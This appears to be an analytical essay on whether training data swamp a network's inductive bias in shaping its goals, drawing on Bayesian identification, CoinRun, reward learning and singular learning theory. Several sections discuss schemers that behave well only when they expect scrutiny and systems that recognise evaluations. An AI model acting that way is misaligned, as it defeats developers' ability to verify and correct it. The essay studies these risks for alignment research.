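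Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological size is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. When a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads converges to a half with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. But the sequences in which this happens also form a meagre set. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads keeps swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Anyone who gave every meagre set zero probability would have to be certain that the share never settles, and no run of tosses could change their mind.

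This is a good reason not to treat "typical" sequences as likely ones, but it does not fully answer Belot. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, observe that his argument requires only that modesty be permissible, not compulsory. They build on a suggestion in Elga (2015), *Bayesian humility*. Bayesians can allow such modesty if they stop requiring countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Dropping this rule has a serious drawback, because the proofs of the stronger convergence theorems rely on it.

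Belot objects to concluding from cases like the coin calculation that open-minded learners converge on every question. He accepts that for a coin of unknown bias, any prior that gives weight to every range of values leads to the truth with an objective chance of 1, whatever the bias is.

Trained networks are at best approximately Bayesian, but the same conditions help show where people disagree about the networks' goals. They mainly disagree about whether rival hypotheses about those goals predict different data.

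## What happens when the evidence cannot tell two goals apart?

If two goals predict the same training data, the odds between them stay exactly where the prior put them. To see this in CoinRun, think of training as Bayesian inference about what earns reward. Let $G_1$ be the hypothesis that reward comes from getting the coin, and $G_2$ that it comes from reaching the right-hand end. Each observation $x_i$ is one episode, meaning the level, the agent's moves and the reward. As long as every coin is at the right-hand end, both hypotheses give each episode the same probability. Every likelihood ratio is then 1:

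$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(G_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} \times 1 \times 1 \times \cdots \times 1 = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

A learner that starts out favouring the right-hand end three to one will still favour it three to one after a billion episodes.

The data can still rule out many other goals. Suppose the prior gives 1 per cent to the coin, 3 per cent to the right-hand end and 96 per cent to other ideas, such as a reward for jumping. Training soon rules out the other ideas, which leaves the coin at 25 per cent and the right-hand end at 75. The coin's probability rises because the data have swamped the prior on whether reward comes from one of these two things, but the right-hand end is still three times as likely as the coin, as it was before training.

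### The part of the prior that survives

Statisticians and economists call this situation partial identification. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they give the data the same probability distribution. The identified set contains all the values that remain compatible with unlimited data of the kind collected. If it contains only one value, that value is identifiable and the prior's influence can fade as data accumulate. If it contains several, the data can narrow the possibilities to that set but no further.

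Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, discusses a study in which researchers took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was in a population. Of the 787 results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If all the missing results were negative, 6.6 per cent of the sample had HIV. If they were all positive, 11.2 per cent did. Testing more people in the same way would measure the ends of this range more precisely, but it would not show where in the range the true rate is. Gustafson starts with a uniform prior for the share of missing results that are positive, and the posterior for that share is also uniform, whatever the recorded results are.

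To put this generally, split the unknowns into two parts. Let $\phi$ be everything that affects the distribution of the data $x$, and let $\lambda$ be whatever is left over. In the HIV study, $\phi$ consists of the population's shares of positive, negative and missing results, and $\lambda$ is the share of missing results that are positive. Then

$$P(\lambda \mid \phi, x) = P(\lambda \mid \phi).$$

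Once $\phi$ is known, the data add no information about $\lambda$. However much data the learner has, its beliefs about $\lambda$ match the conditional prior, which is the prior over $\lambda$ given that value of $\phi$.

For a class of economic models, *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that, as the sample grows, the posterior falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified set but stays above a positive constant inside it. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, add that a prior on the unidentified quantity does not move the boundary of the set. The prior affects only which values inside the set look more likely, and that effect lasts however much data arrive.

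A learner can therefore be confident about something for which it has no evidence. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, compared two kinds of interval estimate for such problems. A Bayesian 95 per cent credible set holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability. A frequentist confidence set comes from a procedure that must cover the true value 95 per cent of the time, whatever that value is. In large samples the Bayesian set is smaller because, as Liao and Simoni explain, the prior still matters. In the HIV example with unlimited data, Gustafson's uniform prior would produce a 95 per cent credible set that excludes a twentieth of the possible range, although no test result counts against the excluded values.

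The disagreement can stay hidden until conditions change. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* describes two hypothetical researchers who use the same model and the same prior for $\phi$ but different conditional priors for $\lambda$. They give every possible dataset the same probability, so no past record can favour one of them over the other, yet their forecasts differ. Similarly, two CoinRun agents with different goals can both score perfectly until someone moves the coin.

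In another of Gustafson's examples, data never change the odds between two models. Researchers want to estimate the average health effect of some exposure in a population made up of two groups. They choose how many people to sample from each group, so their data show the effect within each group but not how common the groups are. One model fixes one group's share of the population at 15 per cent, and another leaves the share open. Every dataset is equally probable under both. AI developers face a similar limit when they choose the mix of training situations, because that mix is no evidence of how often each situation will come up in deployment.

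### Indirect evidence

Data can still reveal something about an unidentified quantity $\lambda$ if the prior links it to an identified quantity $\phi$. Learning $\phi$ then changes the learner's beliefs about $\lambda$, even though its beliefs about $\lambda$ given any particular value of $\phi$ stay fixed.

Gustafson's HIV study compares two models. One assumes that results go missing at random, so infected people are no more likely than others to have a missing result, and it estimates the rate of HIV at about 6.9 per cent. The other makes no such assumption. Nobody can test the assumption directly without the missing results, yet the data favour the model that makes it by a factor of 3.73. This is because the two models, as Gustafson set them up, predict different shares of missing results, and the model without the assumption gave little weight to a share as low as the 4.6 per cent observed.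 If more data were collected and the share of missing results stayed the same, the factor would level off at about 3.8, just under two bits of evidence.

Florens and Simoni prove a general version of this limit. As data accumulate, the posterior mean of an unidentified quantity converges to its prior mean conditional on the identified quantity. Once the learner knows the identified quantity, more data provide no further indirect evidence about the unidentified one.

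For goals, the link would have to come from inductive bias. Imagine a network that learns many games, and suppose its bias makes it likely to pursue the same kind of thing in all of them. Before training there is a 20 per cent chance that it will pursue objects and an 80 per cent chance that it will pursue places. If it pursues objects, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will learn to want the coin in CoinRun. If it pursues places, the chance is 5 per cent. The overall chance that it will want the coin is

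$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22.$$

Now suppose the objects in the other games move around and the network has to chase them, which establishes that it pursues objects there. The chance that it wants the coin in CoinRun rises from 22 to 90 per cent, although no CoinRun level had the coin in a different place. This is consistent with the calculation that used likelihood ratios of 1, because that calculation compared two hypotheses about CoinRun alone, whereas "wants the coin" now makes a prediction about other games as well. Further games cannot raise the figure above 90 per cent, because it comes from the conditional prior.

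Language models train on a great many situations in which honesty and mere agreeableness call for different answers. Supporters of the data-swamping objection could argue that a model with a bias towards consistent motives might carry honesty over to situations its developers never thought to include. But this argument relies on the prior instead of making it irrelevant. How far honesty on questions people can check predicts honesty on questions they can't check depends on inductive bias. If, as Belrose and Pope believe, AI systems learn many habits, each triggered by different contexts, the links between contexts would if anything be weaker.

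### Schemers and the identified set

Indirect evidence helps less against a schemer, which behaves well wherever it expects scrutiny. Good behaviour in one area raises the probability of good behaviour in another, but an honest system and a schemer would both behave well in the first.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) makes the point about training in general. Suppose the training objective depends only on how a system behaves in the episodes that developers score. A system that always complies with a rule and one that complies only when observed behave identically in all those episodes, so they get the same score. According to the paper, inductive bias alone then determines how the system behaves in other episodes. The paper contrasts this with standard cases of goal misgeneralisation such as CoinRun, where the relevant data are sparse but developers can add more. Developers cannot collect data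 on what a system does when nobody is observing it, because collecting the data is a way of observing it.

That last claim is too strong if it is meant to cover real schemers, because a schemer may be wrong about whether anyone is watching. A schemer may also differ slightly from an honest system in ordinary training. Carlsmith points out that it has to spend some of its reasoning on working out how to behave, which might reduce its reward. So a schemer may not be in exactly the same identified set as an honest system. If the difference is very small or very rare, as it may be, what matters is how much data it takes for that difference to count.

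### When the goals rarely disagree

Let $a$ be the fraction of training episodes that are distinguishing situations for two goals, and let $d$ be the average number of bits that each of them gives in favour of the intended goal. All other episodes give zero bits. After $n$ episodes, the evidence for the intended goal is about $n \times a \times d$ bits. If the prior favours the other goal by $b$ bits, the odds become even when

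$$n \approx \frac{b}{a \times d}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the biased coin, with $a \times d$ as the average evidence per observation. Take a prior of a million to one against the intended goal, so $b$ is about 20. Let each distinguishing episode give 5 bits, which means that its outcome is 32 times as probable under the intended goal as under the other one. If one episode in a million is distinguishing, then

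$$n \approx \frac{20}{0.000001 \times 5} = 4{,}000{,}000.$$

Only about four of these 4 million episodes distinguish between the two goals. The table shows how the total changes with the prior and with the rarity of distinguishing episodes, keeping $d$ at 5.

| Distinguishing episodes | Prior of a million to one ($b = 20$) | Prior of a trillion to one ($b = 40$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
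| 1 in a million | 4 million | 8 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| None | Never | Never |

The objectors are right that, as with the coin tosses, the strength of the prior matters much less than the rate at which evidence arrives. When $a = 0$, even a prior of two to one persists however long training continues. A prior-based argument therefore doesn't need a strong prior if the two goals never favor different behavior in training, but even a strong prior isn't enough if they do so fairly often.

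A run of 4 million episodes will contain four useful ones on average, but the actual number can vary a lot by chance. If useful episodes occur at random, about 2 per cent of training runs of that length will contain none, and about 43 per cent will contain fewer than four. It would take about 10 million episodes to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four.

The formula also assumes that the bits are independent and favour the intended goal. But copies of the same conversation are not separate pieces of evidence, and the people who rate answers make mistakes. Suppose they reward the wrong behaviour in one of every five distinguishing episodes, and each mistake counts as 5 bits for the unintended goal. The average then falls from 5 bits to 3 per episode, and the number of episodes needed rises to about 6.7 million. If raters are wrong more than half the time, more data strengthen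 the unintended goal.

The value of $a$ can also change during training. It depends on the goals being compared and, for a schemer, on how well the system recognises a test. A staged opportunity to misbehave may be a distinguishing situation for an early version of a system but not for a later version that recognises it as a test. Adding copies of the test would then increase $n$ while $a$ fell.

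### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A related problem comes up when someone tries to work out an agent's goal by watching it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed early algorithms of this kind in 2000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much about the reward remains unknown even with infinite data, for these algorithms and several others.

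Some of what remains unknown is harmless. For example, give each state $s$ of the environment an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$. If $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, then the new reward

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

makes exactly the same behaviour optimal in every environment. (Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less.) In effect, the agent gets a bonus on entering each state and pays it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out. No observation of optimal behaviour can separate $R$ from $R'$, but nobody needs to. Anyone who counted reward functions as separate goals would count these as different, although an agent that pursued either of them would do the same things. For such pairs, Belrose and Pope's behavioural reply is simply correct.

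Skalse and colleagues give a test for when the ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ produces, and let $g(R)$ be whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as the best way to act. The ambiguity does no harm if, for all reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Most of the data sources they study pass this test when the aim is to act optimally in the same environment the data came from.

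In a different environment the result can be much worse. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B half the time, and the true reward is 1 for each. A reward of 101 for A and −99 for B has the same average, so it explains the expert's behaviour just as well. If the action always leads to B in deployment, the true reward is still 1, but the learned reward is −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of the outcomes have changed, an algorithm could fit the expert's behaviour perfectly and still learn a reward that takes any value in the new environment.

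The theorem applies only when the reward depends on an action's outcome and the data contain no more information than the expert's estimates of each action's long-run value. But Skalse and colleagues show that noisy human comparisons between fragments of behaviour can determine the reward for every transition that is possible in training, given infinite data and a particular pattern of human error. Combining data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Their results assume that the algorithm has the right model of how people produce the data, which is unlikely to be exactly true in practice.

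These results about inverse reinforcement learning apply only partly to training a goal into a system. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent already has a goal, but the data may not be enough for an observer to identify it. In training, the system has no settled goal at the start, so when the data fit several goals, inductive bias and chance determine which one it learns. Developers can influence the outcome by changing the data or the training method. The results carry over most directly to the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because those are fitted to human comparisons. They carry over less well to the system trained with the reward model, since it may not contain anything like a reward function.

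After training, though, developers are in the position of the observer, because the system already has its dispositions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that identifying the system's goal may be harder for them than the standard theory suggests. Results showing that a goal can be identified from behaviour typically assume that the agent acts optimally, doesn't change over time, and behaves the same way however the observer collects the data. A system that recognises evaluations can violate the last assumption.

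Looking inside the system might help, but it didn't in a toy case reported in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). The experimenters trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained on the networks' raw weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. The paper takes this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. I would be cautious about extending this to better methods for studying a network's internal workings, which can look at what the network does with its inputs as well as its weights.

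### Language models with the same loss

Language models are a closer comparison, because training creates the behaviour in question. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that models with the same loss, even on new text from the same source, can behave very differently on prompts that never occur in that source.

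Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb", which are defined by two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and an "a" never follows a "b". A transformer trained on these strings never sees a prompt like "abaa", which breaks the second rule. It could still complete the prompt so that the numbers are equal, but its training loss does not depend on whether it does. Averaged over 20 training runs, the model made the numbers equal for 43.7 per cent of such prompts, compared with zero before training. The researchers attribute this to inductive bias, which they compare to a prior over models.

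They also trained two models with extra data about the forbidden prompts, giving one helpful examples and the other misleading ones. Both reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings as the original model, but completed the forbidden prompts very differently.

The experiment shows that models with equal training loss can behave differently outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about how likely bad behaviour is, because it took deliberately misleading data to produce the worst model. It also partly supports the data-swamping objection, since a suitable addition to the data did change what the models did. And a rule about counting letters is much simpler than a goal. Still, the same reasoning applies to a schemer that never meets an opportunity in training, because the loss doesn't depend on behaviour in situations that have zero probability in training.

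Networks that behave identically can also respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which another group placed a small transformer inside a larger one without changing the function it computed. Training the larger network did not favour this embedded solution over others with the same loss, and the choice of solution made a 10 per cent difference to accuracy after fine-tuning. This is a problem for the claim in *Norms at a Price* that systems with the same behaviour in training receive the same updates. They get the same score, but the update also depends on the parameters that produce the behaviour. Training might therefore change an honest system and a schemer in different ways even while they act alike. This difference would not necessarily favour honesty, and it would be another form of inductive bias.

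Zero probability is an extreme case, and real text contains a little of almost everything. If every possible prompt has some chance of appearing, the best possible model is unique and the data identify it in principle. Reizinger and colleagues show that this may help little in practice. They consider in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. For a simplified kind of training text, they prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, however small, a model can make predictions that are on average within $\varepsilon$ of perfect and still give the wrong answer whenever a prompt with such examples is long enough. These long prompts are so rare that mistakes on them barely affect the average.

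The same holds for goals that rarely disagree. In the example with 4 million episodes, the evidence separating the goals averages only five millionths of a bit per episode. A Bayesian learner adds up these amounts until they outweigh the prior. A neural network adjusts its parameters to reduce an average loss, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so a difference of that size may never have much effect. The formula $b/(a \times d)$ describes an ideal learner, and researchers would need experiments to find out how many distinguishing examples a real network needs.

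## Does the prior fade as networks and datasets both grow?

The theorems about fading priors assume a fixed set of hypotheses as the data grow. But AI developers have enlarged their networks along with their datasets, and a bigger network can compute more functions, so it may take more evidence to single one out. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger accepts that a Bayesian prior fades with more data, but he disagrees with people he had heard conclude from this that inductive biases will become negligible as datasets and models grow. His evidence is a phenomenon called double descent.

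### Double descent

If we train a series of increasingly large networks on the same few thousand labelled images, extra parameters at first reduce the number of mistakes the networks make on new images. Mistakes then become more common as the networks approach the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training example, including any with the wrong label. Statisticians traditionally warned against going further, but networks well past the threshold often make fewer mistakes again. This pattern is called double descent because the error rate falls twice.

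Curve-fitting shows how this can happen. Exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less passes through ten given points, and if the points are noisy, it usually swings wildly between them. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 50 pass through the same points, and some of them swing much less. A method that selects one of these smoother curves can make better predictions from the same ten points.

Every network past the threshold can fit the training data perfectly, so a better fit doesn't explain why the bigger ones do better. Hubinger credits the implicit prior, meaning the bias toward some functions over others that comes from the architecture and stochastic gradient descent. A bigger network can fit the data perfectly in more ways, and training finds a better one. If the bias is roughly toward simplicity, the bigger network ends up computing a simpler function despite having more parameters.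 Hubinger cares about this because he worries about networks that learn to search internally for ways to achieve an objective of their own. He thinks such a network may be a simple, compressed way of doing well in training, so there would be much less reason to worry if simplicity stopped mattering in large models.

Later writers have found double descent less strange than it first seemed. Wilson explains it with the soft inductive biases described earlier, and argues that it isn't unique to neural networks. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn't* describes work by Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov, who explain it using established Bayesian principles.

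A commenter on Hubinger's post, samsamoa, objected that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary. Developers often use early stopping, ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving. The bump in error then disappears, and bigger models are simply better. Hubinger replied that bigger models still seem to have better inductive biases. The commenter didn't deny this, but thought that greater flexibility and better bias both improve performance gradually over the whole range of sizes. So they disagreed about whether there is a sharp change at the threshold. In any case, early stopping doesn't remove inductive bias, because the stopping point helps determine which function training produces.

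### More data or a bigger model?

Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, pointed out in the same comments that "bigger datasets and bigger models" combines two changes with opposite effects. Inductive bias matters less when the dataset grows and the model stays the same size, but it matters more when only the model grows, because picking out the right function then takes more information than before and the dataset provides no more. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", with far too few parameters to fit all their data, so he doubted that anything past the interpolation threshold would matter much for them.

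For pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, the published figures support him. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists how many tokens (words or fragments of words) developers used per parameter. Some recent models use only a fraction of their parameters, the "active" ones, for any given token, so Epoch AI gives one ratio for total parameters and another for active parameters.

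| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. Data have also outnumbered total parameters throughout, but that ratio shows no such clear trend, and Kimi K2's is lower than Chinchilla's.

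Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer another way to judge whether a model is past the threshold. They trained networks on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their example of a current model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. If the same figure holds at that size, the model can memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens, which is far too little to fit its data by rote. Networks trained on real text memorised until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead. Double descent began when the dataset outgrew the network's capacity.

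Fine-tuning uses much less data per parameter. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters on about 100,000 worked examples of tasks such as online research. The examples average 45,000 tokens, so they total about 4.5 billion tokens, or about one for every eight parameters, and the training loss counts only the tokens in the model's own responses.

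Shah's reasoning implies that inductive bias should have more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. This is a problem for the data-swamping objection, since developers do much of their deliberate shaping of a model's behaviour after pretraining. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained parameters rather than random ones, so the network's biases at that point come largely from pretraining. An objector can fairly reply that earlier data have taken over the role of the prior.

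What a network learns depends on the order of its training data, whereas a Bayesian learner that treats its observations as independent reaches the same conclusion in any order. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a warm-up exercise before ordinary pretraining. The models read sequences of operations that put items on a stack or took the top item off, and had to predict what was left. The warm-up added about 1 per cent to the number of training tokens.

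After pretraining, models with and without the warm-up were about equally good at predicting text. But after fine-tuning, the models with the warm-up were generally better at answering questions that take several steps of reasoning, by up to 3.9 points out of 100 on one benchmark. The warm-up exercises helped far less when Shinnick and colleagues mixed them into the text, and not at all when they came after pretraining. The models had at most 360 million parameters, and the experiment concerned a skill rather than a goal. Still, a small early influence lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text, far more data than the warm-up contained, and it did not show up in text prediction, the usual measure of training progress.

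### Learning to add from 992 examples

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* contains a good example of how much inductive bias can contribute. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned to add two numbers, each between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A table that assigned an arbitrary answer to each pair would need $\log_2 19{,}999 \approx 14.3$ bits per entry, which comes to

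$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \log_2 19{,}999 \approx 1.43 \text{ billion bits.}$$

The training set had 992 problems. Their answers supply about

$$992 \times \log_2 19{,}999 \approx 14{,}200 \text{ bits,}$$

or one hundred-thousandth of the total. A learner with no preference among the tables that fit would have one chance in 19,999 of getting a new problem right. The network generalised to new problems all the same, so inductive bias must have supplied the rest.

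Belrose and Pope use this against Carlsmith's counting argument. Far more functions fit the 992 problems and fail elsewhere than fit them and succeed, so a count of functions would lead us to expect failure. The network succeeds even though it can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out data, and these networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on the others. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent.

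This is a strong reply to anyone who counts functions and treats them as equally likely. It doesn't support the claim that data make the prior irrelevant, because all those bad functions still fit the data. Belrose and Pope effectively defend a different view, that the inductive bias of deep learning matters a great deal and is mostly benign.

Data can also overcome a strong prior, as long as the prior gives the correct rule some probability. Suppose a learner gives addition a prior probability of one in a trillion trillion and spreads the rest evenly over all the tables. Each correct answer provides 14.3 bits of evidence for addition, and the prior is only about 80 bits against it. After seven problems, the learner favours addition by about a million to one. However, an arbitrary table is easy to rule out because it differs from addition almost everywhere.

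A rule that nearly always agrees with addition is much harder to eliminate. One example is "add the two numbers, unless the first is 7,777, in which case answer 0". There are 10,000 rules of this kind, one for each possible first number. A training set of 992 problems contains at most 992 different first numbers, so at least 9,008 of these rules fit it perfectly. A network that learns plain addition from this training set does so because its bias disfavours arbitrary exceptions.

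A schemer's behaviour also looks like a rule with an exception: do what the developers want, unless there is a safe opportunity to do something else. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, which counts against a schemer because it must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. Hubinger's simplicity argument implies the opposite, because a schemer that can plan works out the exception for itself, so the network doesn't have to store it separately. Both arguments are about inductive bias, and a large training set doesn't make either of them irrelevant.

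### Measuring the preference for simplicity

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the bias in a system as small as the lamp with seven switches. They wrote each rule as a string of 128 zeros and ones, with one digit for each setting of the switches, and measured its complexity, $K$, by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the string. Then they estimated a network's prior using the method described earlier, with 100 million random settings of its parameters.

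The probability of getting a particular rule fell exponentially with its complexity $K$, roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of rules with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects nearly cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a rule of one complexity as of another. By contrast, a rule picked at random from the whole list is almost always complicated.

Mingard and colleagues also varied the prior while keeping the data the same. They weakened the network's preference for simple rules by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 settings, which left 2⁶⁴ rules (about 20 billion billion) that fitted the training data perfectly. A learner with no preference among these rules did no better than chance on the other 64 settings. The networks with the stronger preference for simple rules made far fewer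 mistakes than those with the weaker one when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. It made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, which wasn't enough to outweigh the sheer number of complicated ones. Bayes' rule shows why the prior mattered so much here. Let $S$ be the training data and $f$ a rule that fits them perfectly. Then $P(S \mid f) = 1$, so

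$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Since $P(S)$ is the same for every rule, all the differences in posterior probability among the rules that fit the data come from the prior. Networks trained by gradient descent behaved much as this calculation predicted. More training data brought the learned rules closer in complexity to the true rule, as the objectors would expect, but it did so by reducing the number of rules that still fit.

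Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. They are more cautious about systems like GPT-4, which they think probably benefit from other biases that the training algorithm introduces.

Predicting goals from a measured bias towards simple functions is also hard. In a comment on Hubinger's post, John Maxwell observed that people in machine learning use "simple" for two properties. Some mean that a function is smooth, so its output changes gradually, and others mean that it has a short description. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth, and a random walk can be smooth without having a short description. The argument from smoothness suggests that schemers are less likely, and the argument from short descriptions suggests that they are more likely, so the prediction depends on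 which kind of simplicity large networks are biased towards.

### When more data favour the simpler solution

A formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the balance between fit and simplicity changes as data accumulate. Each solution that a network might learn has a free energy, approximately

$$F = nL + c \log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the solution's average loss on them, and $c$ is its effective complexity. The posterior probability of a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so a solution with lower free energy $F$ is more probable. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls $c$ the local learning coefficient and uses the formula to argue that training may favor a simple, misaligned solution over a complicated, aligned one.

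The second term comes from counting parameter settings. Many nearby settings of a network's parameters give almost the same function, so a "solution" is a region of settings. More data rule out settings that are slightly off. In an ordinary statistical model, the acceptable range for each parameter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each parameter adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ to the free energy. A solution that needs ten more parameters to be set precisely therefore has a $c$ higher by 5. Neural networks have many parameters that can vary without affecting the output, so even a large network can have a solution with a low $c$.

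For a simple solution A and a more complex solution B, the formula gives

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n(L_B - L_A) + (c_B - c_A)\log n.$$

If the two solutions tie on loss, the first term vanishes and the odds in favour of A are $n^{\,c_B - c_A}$. Adding data then *increases* the effect of the bias towards the simpler solution. With a complexity difference of 5, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are about 10³⁰ to one after a million examples and 10⁴⁵ to one after a billion.

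This is consistent with the earlier result that data never change the odds between hypotheses with identical predictions. That result compares two exact functions, while the free-energy formula compares two regions, and most of the settings in each region make slightly wrong predictions. The complex solution has more ways of being slightly wrong, so accumulating data rule out more of its region.

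If the complex solution has even a slightly lower loss, however, it eventually wins, because the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only in proportion to $\log n$. In the earlier example, two goals called for different behaviour in one episode in a million, and each such episode gave 5 bits in favour of the intended goal. The intended goal needed about 4 million episodes to overcome a fixed prior of a million to one against it. If the intended goal is instead more complex by 5, then after 4 million episodes the complexity term is worth about 110 bits against it, and the data have supplied only 20 bits in its favour. The objectors are right that enough data will favour the intended goal, but the two goals become equally probable only at about 25 million episodes, roughly six times as many as with the fixed prior.

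These calculations describe an ideal Bayesian learner, and real training is only roughly Bayesian. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. They cite one experiment in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex one with a lower loss. The formula would predict this if more training steps work like more data.

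The formula also doesn't determine which goal is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the aligned solution to be more complicated, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut could handle most training examples without them. That is plausible for a complete account of human values, but less clear for a goal like "do what the user is asking for", particularly if pretraining has already taught the network what people usually mean.

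### If simplicity decides, who chooses the data?

Zack M. Davis and Duncan Sabien argued about what follows from this bias in a 2025 exchange on LessWrong. Sabien had compared trained AIs to a collection of irregular shapes in an essay. Many different shapes pass the same test, he argued, and most of them look nothing like what the programmers had in mind. Davis objected that the comparison leaves out inductive bias. He argued that gradient descent finds, to a first approximation, the simplest function that fits the data, because simple functions take up large regions of parameter space that training can easily reach. He concluded that the existence of many other functions that would pass the test is no reason to expect training to find one of them, and that pessimists have to explain whether the simplest function is misaligned.

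Davis concludes that people can get a good idea of what a language model will be like by looking at its training data. A developer can supply billions of examples of the desired behaviour, and the main danger is choosing the wrong examples or rewarding the wrong things. Davis takes that danger very seriously and expects it to grow once AIs train other AIs on machine-written data faster than people can check it.

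Sabien accepts that the bias towards simple functions is real and gives some hope, but thinks it is too weak to solve the problem. Sabien argues that nobody knows how to choose the right data and that, as in computer security, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks they have constrained a system in every way that matters. Another participant added that if nobody knows which simple function best fits a future system's training data, there is no reason to assume that function will be safe. Davis again answered that we should look at the data, but claimed only that this makes today's language models seem fairly safe, not that future systems will be.

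Davis's argument depends on the prior, although it can sound like the data-swamping objection, especially when Davis says that "the model is the dataset". The data determine which function a network learns only if the network reliably learns the simplest function that fits them. Mingard and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same 64 settings of the switches, and the networks learned different rules because they differed in how strongly they favoured simplicity. For many practical purposes, being able to predict what a dataset will produce would be as good as making the prior irrelevant. Developers may be able to do this if every large network has much the same bias, but they would have to understand that bias.

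This makes choosing the data harder, because what is simple for a network may not be what stands out to a person. Davis mentions a 2019 finding that image classifiers often make bizarre mistakes because they rely on real patterns in the data that help with prediction but that people find counterintuitive. Someone looking through the original CoinRun levels would probably describe a game about collecting coins. To see that the levels needed changing, they would have to notice that "go right" fits every level just as well, and suspect that a network would learn it more easily.

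## Do different networks trained on the same data end up alike?

A model's training data would be a good guide to its behaviour if every large network learned much the same thing from the same dataset. The engineer James Betker reported something close to this in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), a short blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker had observed that, with enough parameters and training time, convolutional image generators produced the same images as transformer ones. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and so doesn't depend on its architecture, its settings or the algorithm that trains it.

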